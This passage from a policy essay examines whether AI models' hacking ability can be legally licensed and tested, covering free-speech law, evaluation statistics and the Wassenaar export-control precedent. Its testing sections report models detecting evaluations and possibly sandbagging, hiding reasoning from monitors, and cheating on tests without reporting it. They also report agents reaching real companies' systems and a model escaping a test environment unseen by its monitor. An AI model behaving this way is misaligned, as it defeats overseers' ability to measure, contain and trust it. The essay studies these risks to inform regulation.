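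Chilson also called for more aggressive action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC could pursue a developer that advertised safeguards it knew did not work. A case against a developer that openly sold a dangerous model would be harder, although the FTC might argue that the sale was unfair to consumers. In data-security cases, the FTC has ordered companies to accept many years of outside assessments, so a settlement with an AI developer could require regular hacking tests. The settlement would bind only the company that signed it.

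### Is a release permit a limit on free speech?

Congress could pass a law giving an agency the power to require a license, but the law would still have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from speaking until the government approves. Requiring a permit to release a model would be a prior restraint only if releasing the model counts as speech.

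The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a license to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it and discuss it at academic conferences. A federal district court agreed with him in 1996 that the program was speech. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the license requirement for source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The panel's ruling is not binding, because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a new decision.

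In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The encryption cases therefore give developers a serious argument against a license requirement, but they do not rule one out.

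Mark and Scher think courts would probably extend First Amendment protection to training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not to an AI system's weights, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to express an idea to another person. They compare weights to object code, which they say the appeals court in *Bernstein* refused to protect. This overstates the precedent, because the panel ruled on source code and left the status of object code open.

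They think courts will protect text outputs that a person creates with a model, much like other speech people make with tools. They do not expect courts to give the model rights of its own. Salib, a law professor they cite, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech at all.

There are good arguments on the other side. Critics say that a language model's function cannot be separated from its expression, because its function is to produce language. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh stresses that the First Amendment also protects listeners. Courts have protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, and on this view users have an interest in a model's answers even if the model has no rights. Another objection is that retraining a model to pass a government test might change what it says about lawful subjects. Researchers found that training a model to write insecure code could similarly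 make it malicious in unrelated conversations.

If courts see a release permit as a restriction on speech, the outcome will depend partly on what the test measures. A rule aimed at particular ideas or topics must satisfy strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral rule has to meet a lower standard. Mark and Scher expect AI licensing to involve both kinds of rule.

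A hacking test should be easier to defend in court than most tests, because the examiner records whether the model breaks into a simulated network and can ignore any opinions it expresses. Courts have upheld restrictions on software because of what it does, including registration rules for sellers of automated trading programs and limits on code for making untraceable guns. A test that asked a model to explain hacking techniques would be closer to regulating content, especially if the same explanations appeared in textbooks.

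The government might win even under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in skills such as peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The ruling helps a regulator defend a license meant to prevent a future cyberattack, but a ban on helping named terrorist groups is much narrower than a license covering every user of a model.

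A licensing system also needs fair procedures. When licensing affects speech, the Supreme Court has required clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher think licensing can meet these conditions. Secret orders would be less likely to meet them. An open-ended letter with no published standard, like the one Anthropic received in June, fails at least the requirement for clear standards.

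### What only Congress can do

Only Congress can require every covered developer to submit a model for testing before an American release and give an official the power to block the release. A general duty to obtain a certificate would also require an act of Congress. Congress could also settle whether online access to a model counts as an export and whether carelessly letting a model break into real systems should be a federal offense. In the meantime, the executive branch can improve voluntary testing and write stricter purchasing rules.

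A statute would be more likely to survive in court if it named the responsible agency and made clear that the agency's authority covers both online access to models and the publication of their weights. Congress could leave the design of the hacking test to the agency, but the statute would need to specify what kind of danger the test must address and what the agency may do about a model that fails. A standard based on what a model can do to a network, rather than on the views in its output, would be easier to defend under the First Amendment.

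A statute would also have to address how slowly agencies make rules. Under ordinary procedures, the White House may take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90 days. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6.

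Congress can shorten this process by exempting an agency from White House review or public comment. Existing law also makes exceptions for emergencies and for military and foreign affairs, but a developer could challenge an agency's use of them, so an explicit exemption would be safer. The agency would still have to explain its choices and apply them consistently, because courts strike down "arbitrary" or "capricious" rules. Congress could reasonably let the agency update its technical tests quickly, while guaranteeing written reasons and a prompt appeal to a judge for any developer the agency turns down.

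## Can tests measure hacking ability well enough to certify a model?

A statute could let an agency block a model's release, but the agency would need test results good enough to justify that decision. Current tests can show convincingly that a model can hack, but they are much worse at showing that it cannot, which is what a developer would have to show under a legal limit on capability.

### The main kinds of test

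The simplest test is an isolated challenge, often called "capture the flag". The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a small system, and the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve it. These challenges are easy to score and repeat. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its challenges by difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level ones. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

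A high score can mislead because each challenge isolates one skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96.3% of such challenges in the company's own tests, but Axios reports that it still struggled to decide which flaws were worth exploiting. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack on AISI's simulated company network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Testers can also give a model real software and ask it to find previously unknown flaws, as the security firm Irregular does in its FrontierCyber test. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none at the Elite level. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, and also no Elite challenges. Both models solved a slightly larger share of Hard challenges than Medium ones, so the labels don't seem to match what models find difficult. A legal limit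 of "no Hard challenges" would depend on labels like these.

The main advantage of testing a model on real software is that it cannot have memorized a flaw nobody had found. But a model that finds nothing is hard to judge, because the software may not contain a flaw that testers could reasonably expect the model to find. Once the vendor publishes a fix, the flaw is also much less useful for testing the next model.

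A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to chain many steps together. It comes closest to a real attack, but it takes a long time to build and represents only one network. Irregular also runs full attack scenarios that require a model to plan, adapt and recover from its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

All these tests measure a model working alone. To find out how much a model helps a human attacker, researchers would give it to one group of people, leave a comparison group with its usual tools, and see how far each group got. AISI says on its research blog that it has developed a narrower method, which measures how text-based models can assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Studies that compare groups of people are slow. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting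 a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%, and the developer might release a better model before they finished. But certification without these studies would have a serious gap, because a model that can't complete an attack alone may still make an unskilled criminal much more dangerous.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to get from first reconnaissance to full control. In spring 2026 the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The average is useful because Opus 4.6 would score zero on a pass-or-fail basis, even though it typically got halfway.

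Mythos Preview failed a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A later saved version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

The ranges in AISI's spring tests had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

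Zero Energy was a much harder target. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 of its runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

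The conditions favored the models because safeguards were off and there were no active defenders. The setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the start may also explain part of its speed advantage. The results show that these models can take over a well-built network that nobody is watching. In the median run, a security team would have had most of a day to notice and stop GPT-6.2 Astra.

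AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Yet GPT-6 Astra solved no Elite challenges in Irregular's test. A regulator could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model depending on which target it accepted as "hardened".

### What ten runs can prove

If a model fails a cyber range in all 10 of its runs, an examiner can say with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below about 26%. This is because a model with a chance p of success in each run has a (1 − p)^10 chance of failing all 10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. A model that could take over the network one time in five would still have an 11% chance of failing every run and so passing the examination.

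Successes in only a few runs give an estimate of the true success rate that is just as imprecise. The last column below gives the range of true success rates compatible with each result, using the standard 95% interval.

| Range and model | Result | Compatible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones, later Mythos checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
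| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The later Mythos checkpoint was probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower. But if the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would still produce a gap as large as 3 against 6 more than a third of the time. The Astra results are much clearer, because even at the low end of each interval the model usually succeeds.

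Certifying that a model *cannot* do something takes far more runs. To show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 1%, an examiner needs 299 runs with no successes, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. At $168 each, those runs would cost about $50,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because $168 is the median for successful runs and a failing model may use up its whole budget. Even at ten times the cost, a company with $500 million in revenue could easily pay.

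Examiners can also avoid wasting runs with a tool released by AISI that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

A 1% success rate is not obviously safe, because attackers can try repeatedly. An attacker whose model succeeds exactly 1% of the time would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 299 independent attempts, though a real company's defenders would probably notice long before the 299th.

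The calculation also covers only one network. Running Zero Energy 299 times would measure how reliably a model can break into that network, but would reveal much less about whether it could break into a hospital with different software. A regulator would need a variety of ranges, and a team that spent five months on each would need about four years to build ten.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

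Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. If they do it badly, hundreds of runs will give a precise result that understates the model's ability.

Test results depend heavily on how much computing the model may use. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) in each run on its ranges. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. AISI later found that raising such caps changes the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the field appears to be moving. An examiner could therefore judge a model to be below a capability ceiling only because the test stopped too early.

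A model's hacking ability also depends on its tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers use a model together with software that gives it tools and lets it act. Booz Allen is a defense consultancy that urges more government work on cyber offense, but its point is consistent with AISI's experience with computing budgets. The US Department of Energy's Stormbreaker testbed lets users change one component at a time, such as the prompt, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect. Users can also make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails.

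This approach produces more useful evidence than a single score, but it cannot account for tools that appear after the test. At most, an examiner could honestly certify that a model failed with the tools and budget it was given on the date of the test.

Under a capability ceiling, the developer would also benefit from weak elicitation, so it would have little reason to show the examiner how to get the best from its model. Regulators would therefore need examiners who can work that out themselves, which is one reason to accredit laboratories before relying on their results.

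### Models that recognize a test

A model may also hold back on its own. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as intended. This doesn't mean the model was sure, and the test did not measure hacking skill. But a model that can recognize an alignment test may well recognize a hacking test too, and it could then deliberately fail.

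Nothing suggests that the Astra models held back on Zero Energy, which they took over every time they finished a run. Holding back is mainly a concern with low scores, because a model that failed deliberately would look much like one that lacked the skill.

Models can learn a lot from their surroundings. When AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside an isolated test environment, the agent named the institute, inferred the identity of a human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though AISI had taken countermeasures beforehand. OpenAI also finds that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from tools can reveal that a model is being tested.

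Examiners have often looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI found that, without writing out its work, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best previous result was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. A model with these abilities could in principle decide to fail a test without writing anything suspicious. AISI has run an exercise comparing ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance, but a regulator would need a method that still works on new models.

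### Models that cheat

Models can also get credit for skills they haven't shown. In July 2026 AISI described models that solved cyber tasks by going outside the task's scope to exploit the test itself. Every model it checked for this behavior had tried to cheat. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning.

The models cheated often enough to affect a certificate. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and that Claude Mythos Preview, which cheated least, did so in 7.8%. AISI had not asked any of the models to cheat, and it found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to.

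An examiner who checks only whether the model retrieved the flag will count some of these runs as successes, so someone has to review what the model did. This may be hard to judge, because a model that breaks out of its assigned task to find the answer has not shown the intended skill but may have shown another dangerous one.

Errors in the tests add to the problem. AISI once accidentally gave a model a misconfigured challenge that was impossible to solve. CyberScoop reports that the model kept trying to cheat, and wrote and ran code to do so.

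### When tests reached real companies

A model that goes beyond its task in a fully isolated environment mainly spoils the result. Several tests in the summer of 2026 were connected to the outside world, and the consequences were more serious.

In the best-known case, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not involved. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that Astra later became the first model OpenAI rated Critical. The models that broke into Hugging Face therefore did not have that rating, and a rule blocking only "Critical" models would not have stopped their release.

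OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on August 28.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that models from Google and Meta, like those from OpenAI and Anthropic, reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases the models got in by basic means. A model too weak to beat a hardened range may therefore still cause harm if a test is badly contained.

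AISI then had its own incident from July 25 to 28, when agents working on two of its cyber challenges acted against real people and organizations on the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the investigation found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm. AISI discovered the problem on July 28, when it noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

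AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what criminals could do with the models, according to its *Incident Report*. It had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, the law firm Pinsent Masons says. A company that hires human testers would normally give them written limits, and AI testers need them at least as much. But instructions cannot replace containment, since a model may ignore or misunderstand them.

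AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. By October 1 it could resume most of its testing. If American developers had needed a certificate from a single testing body, a similar pause of about two months could have delayed every release waiting for a test.

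Real-time monitoring also has limits. In a later AISI simulation, Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, had the chance to escape a weak test environment while a monitor checked its actions but not its reasoning. When it tried, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

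Because of these incidents, testers must weigh safety against realism. Cutting off the internet makes a test safer, but it removes tools that a real attacker would have and may make it easier for the model to recognize the test. A convincing copy of the internet would help with both problems, but is hard to build. Until testers have one, they should treat a low score from a tightly contained test as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

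### When two tests disagree

A regulator could avoid some of these difficulties by testing a model's safeguards instead of its raw ability. But that would measure something different, and a model that fails one kind of test could pass the other. For example, one rule might require that a model be unable to take over Zero Energy with its safeguards off, while another might require that it refuse at least 90% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests.

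| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Took over Zero Energy | Never | In every finished run |
| Refused jailbreak requests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Verdict under the capability rule | Pass | Fail |
| Verdict under the safeguards rule | Fail | Pass |

Each verdict fits a different threat. If thieves steal a model's parameters and remove its safeguards, its raw ability matters most, and Astra is far more dangerous. An ordinary criminal with a paid account has to get past the safeguards first, and would get help from Sol much more easily, though that help would be less capable.

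A 91.5% refusal rate also gives limited protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 26 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may ban the account, but attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that finds "universal jailbreaks", which work across many requests, even against the best-defended systems.

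The result of a safeguards test can also go out of date within days. Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards two days after the model's release, so a certificate based on those safeguards would have needed at least one new test in the first month.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

Capability thresholds last only slightly longer than that. AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the hardest cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The previous November, it had estimated 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length would roughly triple during the seven or eight months that an ordinary federal rule can spend in review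 and public comment.

A model can cross a threshold for hacking ability without its developers aiming for it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees cyber skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and autonomy. An examiner would therefore need to retest models after major general upgrades, including upgrades that developers did not consider relevant to security.

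An old threshold could also block models that add little danger. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A threshold that sensibly kept a new ability off the market in January might by August block an ability that anyone could get by downloading an open-weight model.

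The systems that tests imitate also change. Martin reports that software makers issued fixes at record rates in the months after June 2026, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned about AI and cyberattacks. A test range that accurately represented a well-run company network in 2026 may resemble a poorly maintained one in 2028. A legal definition such as "hardened systems" could last longer than a named test, but developers would have more room to dispute it.

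### Secret tests and public ones

Public tests let anyone look for faulty tasks, repeat the runs, and check whether a developer used an unusually large or small budget. But developers can also train their models on the tasks, either deliberately or because the tasks have spread across the internet.

Tests also stop measuring improvement once a model gets a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, so ExploitBench cannot distinguish it from a stronger successor. Astra's ability appears to be real, because it also found previously unknown flaws in browser and operating system targets, but it would be hard to rule out that familiar tasks raised its score.

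Secret tests are much harder to memorize or game, which is the best reason for the National Security Agency to keep its benchmark tasks classified. But each use leaks some information, because a developer that runs its model through a test several times will learn something from the scores alone, and a careless setup may expose the tasks.

Secrecy also hides mistakes, which even good testers make. AISI, one of the world's most experienced testers, has run an impossible challenge and accidentally given a model extra access. Outsiders know about both errors because AISI published them. If a classified test had a similar flaw, a developer might lose the right to sell a model and be unable to show why the result was wrong. A flaw that made the test too hard could allow a dangerous model to be certified, and the developer would have no reason to complain.

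When testing a model for a release decision, the examiner should keep the current tasks secret but could publish the kinds of skill tested, the computing budget, the number of runs, the rules on cheating and unfinished runs, and the pass mark. It could also release old tasks once models have solved them, so that researchers can check their quality. A second team with access to the secret tasks should be able to repeat a disputed test. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have already jointly evaluated the cyber abilities of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models.

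## Would licensing reduce harm, or mainly burden defenders?

Even a perfectly accurate test of a model's hacking ability would measure an ability that defenders also need. A licensing requirement that kept a model from criminals could also keep it from the people who fix the software those criminals attack. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends mostly on who can use the model while licensing delays its release, and how soon a comparable model appears that the requirement doesn't cover.

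### One flaw, two users

At the Pwn2Own hacking contests, researchers break into phones and browsers through flaws they discovered. In 2015 the main sponsor was HP's Zero Day Initiative, which bought every flaw shown at the contest and immediately sent the details to the software's maker, according to the security news site Threatpost. The maker uses those details to write a fix, but a criminal who had them could break into any device that had not yet received it.

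Harmful and defensive uses are difficult to tell apart by looking at the work itself. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, explained that software makers give low priority to flaws that their existing protections already block. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed therefore often has to build a working attack. Defenders also attack criminals' software. Cisco, for example, released an exploit for the TeslaCrypt ransomware that let victims recover their files.

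AI developers face the same difficulty when they write safeguards. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Ferren reports critics' complaints that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused cyber-related questions and passed them to weaker models. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 government review of open-weight models, says more generally that advances in offensive ability may also strengthen defense, because the same skills find flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed.

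Attackers can benefit from a model sooner than defenders, however, because they can use a new flaw the day the model finds it, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and get every user to install it. Delaying a model's general release gives defenders a head start if they already have the model and can use the time. If they have to wait too, they get no head start and go without the tool during the delay.

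### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The closest precedent for licensing AI hacking ability is an attempt to license hacking software. During the Arab Spring of 2011, activists and journalists found that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. In 2013 Britain and France negotiated new controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 countries coordinated their export rules at the time (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

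The group defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. Members agreed to require export licenses for systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not for the software itself. The requirement covered the spying kits that companies such as Hacking Team sold to police forces, and appeared to leave researchers free to exchange samples of malicious code. But the controls also covered "technology" for developing intrusion software, which could include a detailed explanation of how an attack works.

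The US version was much broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a license for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weaknesses. Officials would by default deny licenses for anything with "zero-day" capabilities (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) or "rootkit" capabilities (ways to hide an intruder's presence). They could also demand source code. The digital rights group EFF (2015) argued that the proposal went much further than Britain's rules and that Wassenaar did not require the additional controls.

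The rule drew almost 300 comments. Google's Martin and Willis (2015) wrote that the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, because the rule could apply to emails, bug reports and some conversations between its engineers. They argued that nobody should need a license to report a bug to the company that can fix it.

Bratus objected that the rule would cover malware sandboxes, isolated environments where defenders run captured malicious code to study it. It would also cover tools that find flaws automatically by generating working attacks, which are the closest equivalent to today's AI models. He argued that it would favor attackers, because defenders have to protect whole organizations and so rely more on automation.

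Most of these were predictions by people the rule would have affected, but some evidence supported them. HP withdrew from the November 2015 contest in Japan, which had already adopted the Wassenaar controls, because it saw no quick way to license the transfer of flaws during the event. HP had reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal advice, though its manager would not confirm the figure. Still, the contest was due to go ahead with a new sponsor, and HP planned to return for the next one in Vancouver. Both the organizer and HP found Canada's version of the controls much clearer than Japan's, so careful drafting could remove part of the burden.

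A member of the US negotiating group wrote in The Hill that every other Wassenaar country had already adopted the 2013 controls in its national rules while the United States paused. If the controls alone had crippled security research, the damage should have been visible in those countries. One sponsor missing one contest is fairly modest damage, although it would be hard to detect researchers who quietly stopped sharing their work.

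The Commerce Department dropped its proposal and tried to change the international text instead. Other members refused in 2016 but agreed in December 2017. The new wording narrowed the software controls to "command and control" of intrusion software and exempted ordinary software updates and technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. Hinck noted that the definition of intrusion software remained broad.

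The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) put this into US law. It created a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send these tools to most destinations without applying for a license. Exporters still need a license for a few heavily sanctioned countries, and for many government customers and some private customers in countries of concern. They also lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

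The bureau expected the rule to add about 170 license applications a year across the industry, at a total cost of $2,520. It assumed half an hour of paperwork per application at $30 an hour, which excludes the kind of legal advice HP paid for. The rule is still far narrower than one that might have required tens of thousands of licenses from Google alone. It took effect on March 7, 2022, according to Mondaq, more than eight years after the original agreement.

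### What the precedent can teach about AI

The 2021 rule is narrower mainly because it depends on who receives a tool and what they intend to do with it. The 2015 proposal relied much more on what the tool could do, and defenders' tools can do most of what attackers' tools can.

There is also a good case for the controls. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, conclude that export controls and sanctions have produced "significant results" against the spread and misuse of surveillance tools. License applications give governments a record of who is selling spyware to whom, and a company that sells without permission can be prosecuted. The evidence that the controls reduced abuse is weaker. Critics have accused member governments of approving sales to states that misused the tools, and only Britain and Switzerland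 publish enough detail about these exports for outsiders to identify the licenses.

The comparison with AI fails in one important respect, because companies design the controlled surveillance tools only for police and intelligence agencies. Bromley and Maletta call these tools "single-use" for that reason, and they found just 43 spyware makers, in 18 countries. A general-purpose AI model can also write a school essay or fix a spreadsheet, and the largest developers have hundreds of millions of users. Such a model is probably not "specially designed" for intrusion, so the Wassenaar wording would not cover it, while a rule based on capability would also restrict its harmless uses.

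In another respect, AI models would be easier to license than hacking tools. A few developers would apply once for each major model, whereas the 2015 proposal could have required a license each time a researcher shared something. Defenders would therefore face little paperwork, and their main burden would be waiting for each model to be licensed.

### Models outside the rule

A US licensing requirement could cover American developers, including those that publish open-weight models, though the current voluntary framework reportedly excludes such models. It would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that anyone could download. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that such models are already so useful to attackers that limiting access to the strongest American ones no longer serves a purpose.

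Whether licensing would reduce harm depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that they now lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. Clark adds that the gap is somewhat longer on cyber ranges.

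The results for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, support this. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The British and American government testers still judged it able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a target and initial access. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. Closed models began solving them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had reached that first threshold by the summer.

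Measures of general ability give similar figures. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A lead of roughly half a year in hacking ability is therefore a reasonable assumption. AISI published its estimate before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the current gap could be larger.

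Licensing may itself affect how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The Decoder reports that the Kimi results lend some support to accusations that Chinese companies distill American models. If they do, holding back an American model would also delay the Chinese models distilled from it, and licensing would provide more time than the current gap suggests. Nobody has shown how much of the Chinese progress comes from distillation.

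### How much of a head start a license buys

Suppose a license delays a model's general release by *D* months, and a comparable model becomes available outside the rule after *L* months. Defenders need *P* months with the model to find the flaws it can detect and install the fixes. If they get the model on the first day of the delay, they have *D* or *L* months, whichever is shorter, before attackers get that model or a comparable one. Attackers then have *P* − min(*D*, *L*) months to exploit unpatched systems, or no time if that is zero or less.

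The table below uses a lead of five months, which is within AISI's range. The patching times are assumptions: three months for a well-staffed company and eight for a hospital with old equipment it can rarely switch off.

| General release | Do defenders get the model first? | Exposure with three-month patching | Exposure with eight-month patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | No | 3 months | 8 months |
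| After 1 month | Yes | 2 months | 7 months |
| After 5 months | Yes | None | 3 months |
| After 12 months | Yes | None | 3 months |
| After 5 months | No | 3 months | 8 months |

A five-month delay with early access for defenders would fully protect the company and greatly help the hospital. Extending the delay to 12 months would add no protection, because attackers would have the foreign model after five months, and it would deny ordinary customers the American model for another seven. If defenders also had to wait five months, both organizations would be exposed for as long as under an immediate release, but later. The delay would still be useful if they spent it improving their defenses in other ways.

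Short delays provide little protection. The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, which would shorten a three-month exposure by about a seventh, and only for organizations that benefited from the preview.

Attackers may also get the licensed model early. Outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still restricting it, and Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards within two days. If a criminal group gets a model after one month, a five-month delay protects defenders from that group no more than a one-month delay would.

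Early access can protect organizations that don't have it. A browser maker with the model can write a patch for all its users. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch fixed, so a hospital that is slow to install it may be at greater risk than before. New models also arrive faster than some organizations can patch. GPT-6 Astra came eight weeks after GPT-5.6's general release, so an organization that takes eight months to patch would face several stronger models before it had finished responding to the first.

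The calculation treats patching time as fixed, which favors licensing. Ferren wants as many defenders as possible to have these models, even if some criminals get them too. If wide access got thousands more people finding and fixing flaws, patching might take one month instead of three. An immediate release would then leave systems exposed for one month, while a one-month delay with early access for only a few partners would leave them exposed for two. The result would reverse if wide access mainly produced more bug reports, because software makers would still need staff to fix the bugs and customers would still need to install the updates. Nobody seems to have measured which outcome is more likely.

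Licensing could also burden foreign defenders. Ferren points out that American military bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, so the United States benefits when Japanese companies secure their networks. He also reports that Canada's prime minister warned other G7 leaders that the Fable export ban showed the danger of relying on American models. If allies had to wait for a license, they could turn to Chinese models that they can download and keep.

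### Do large companies benefit?

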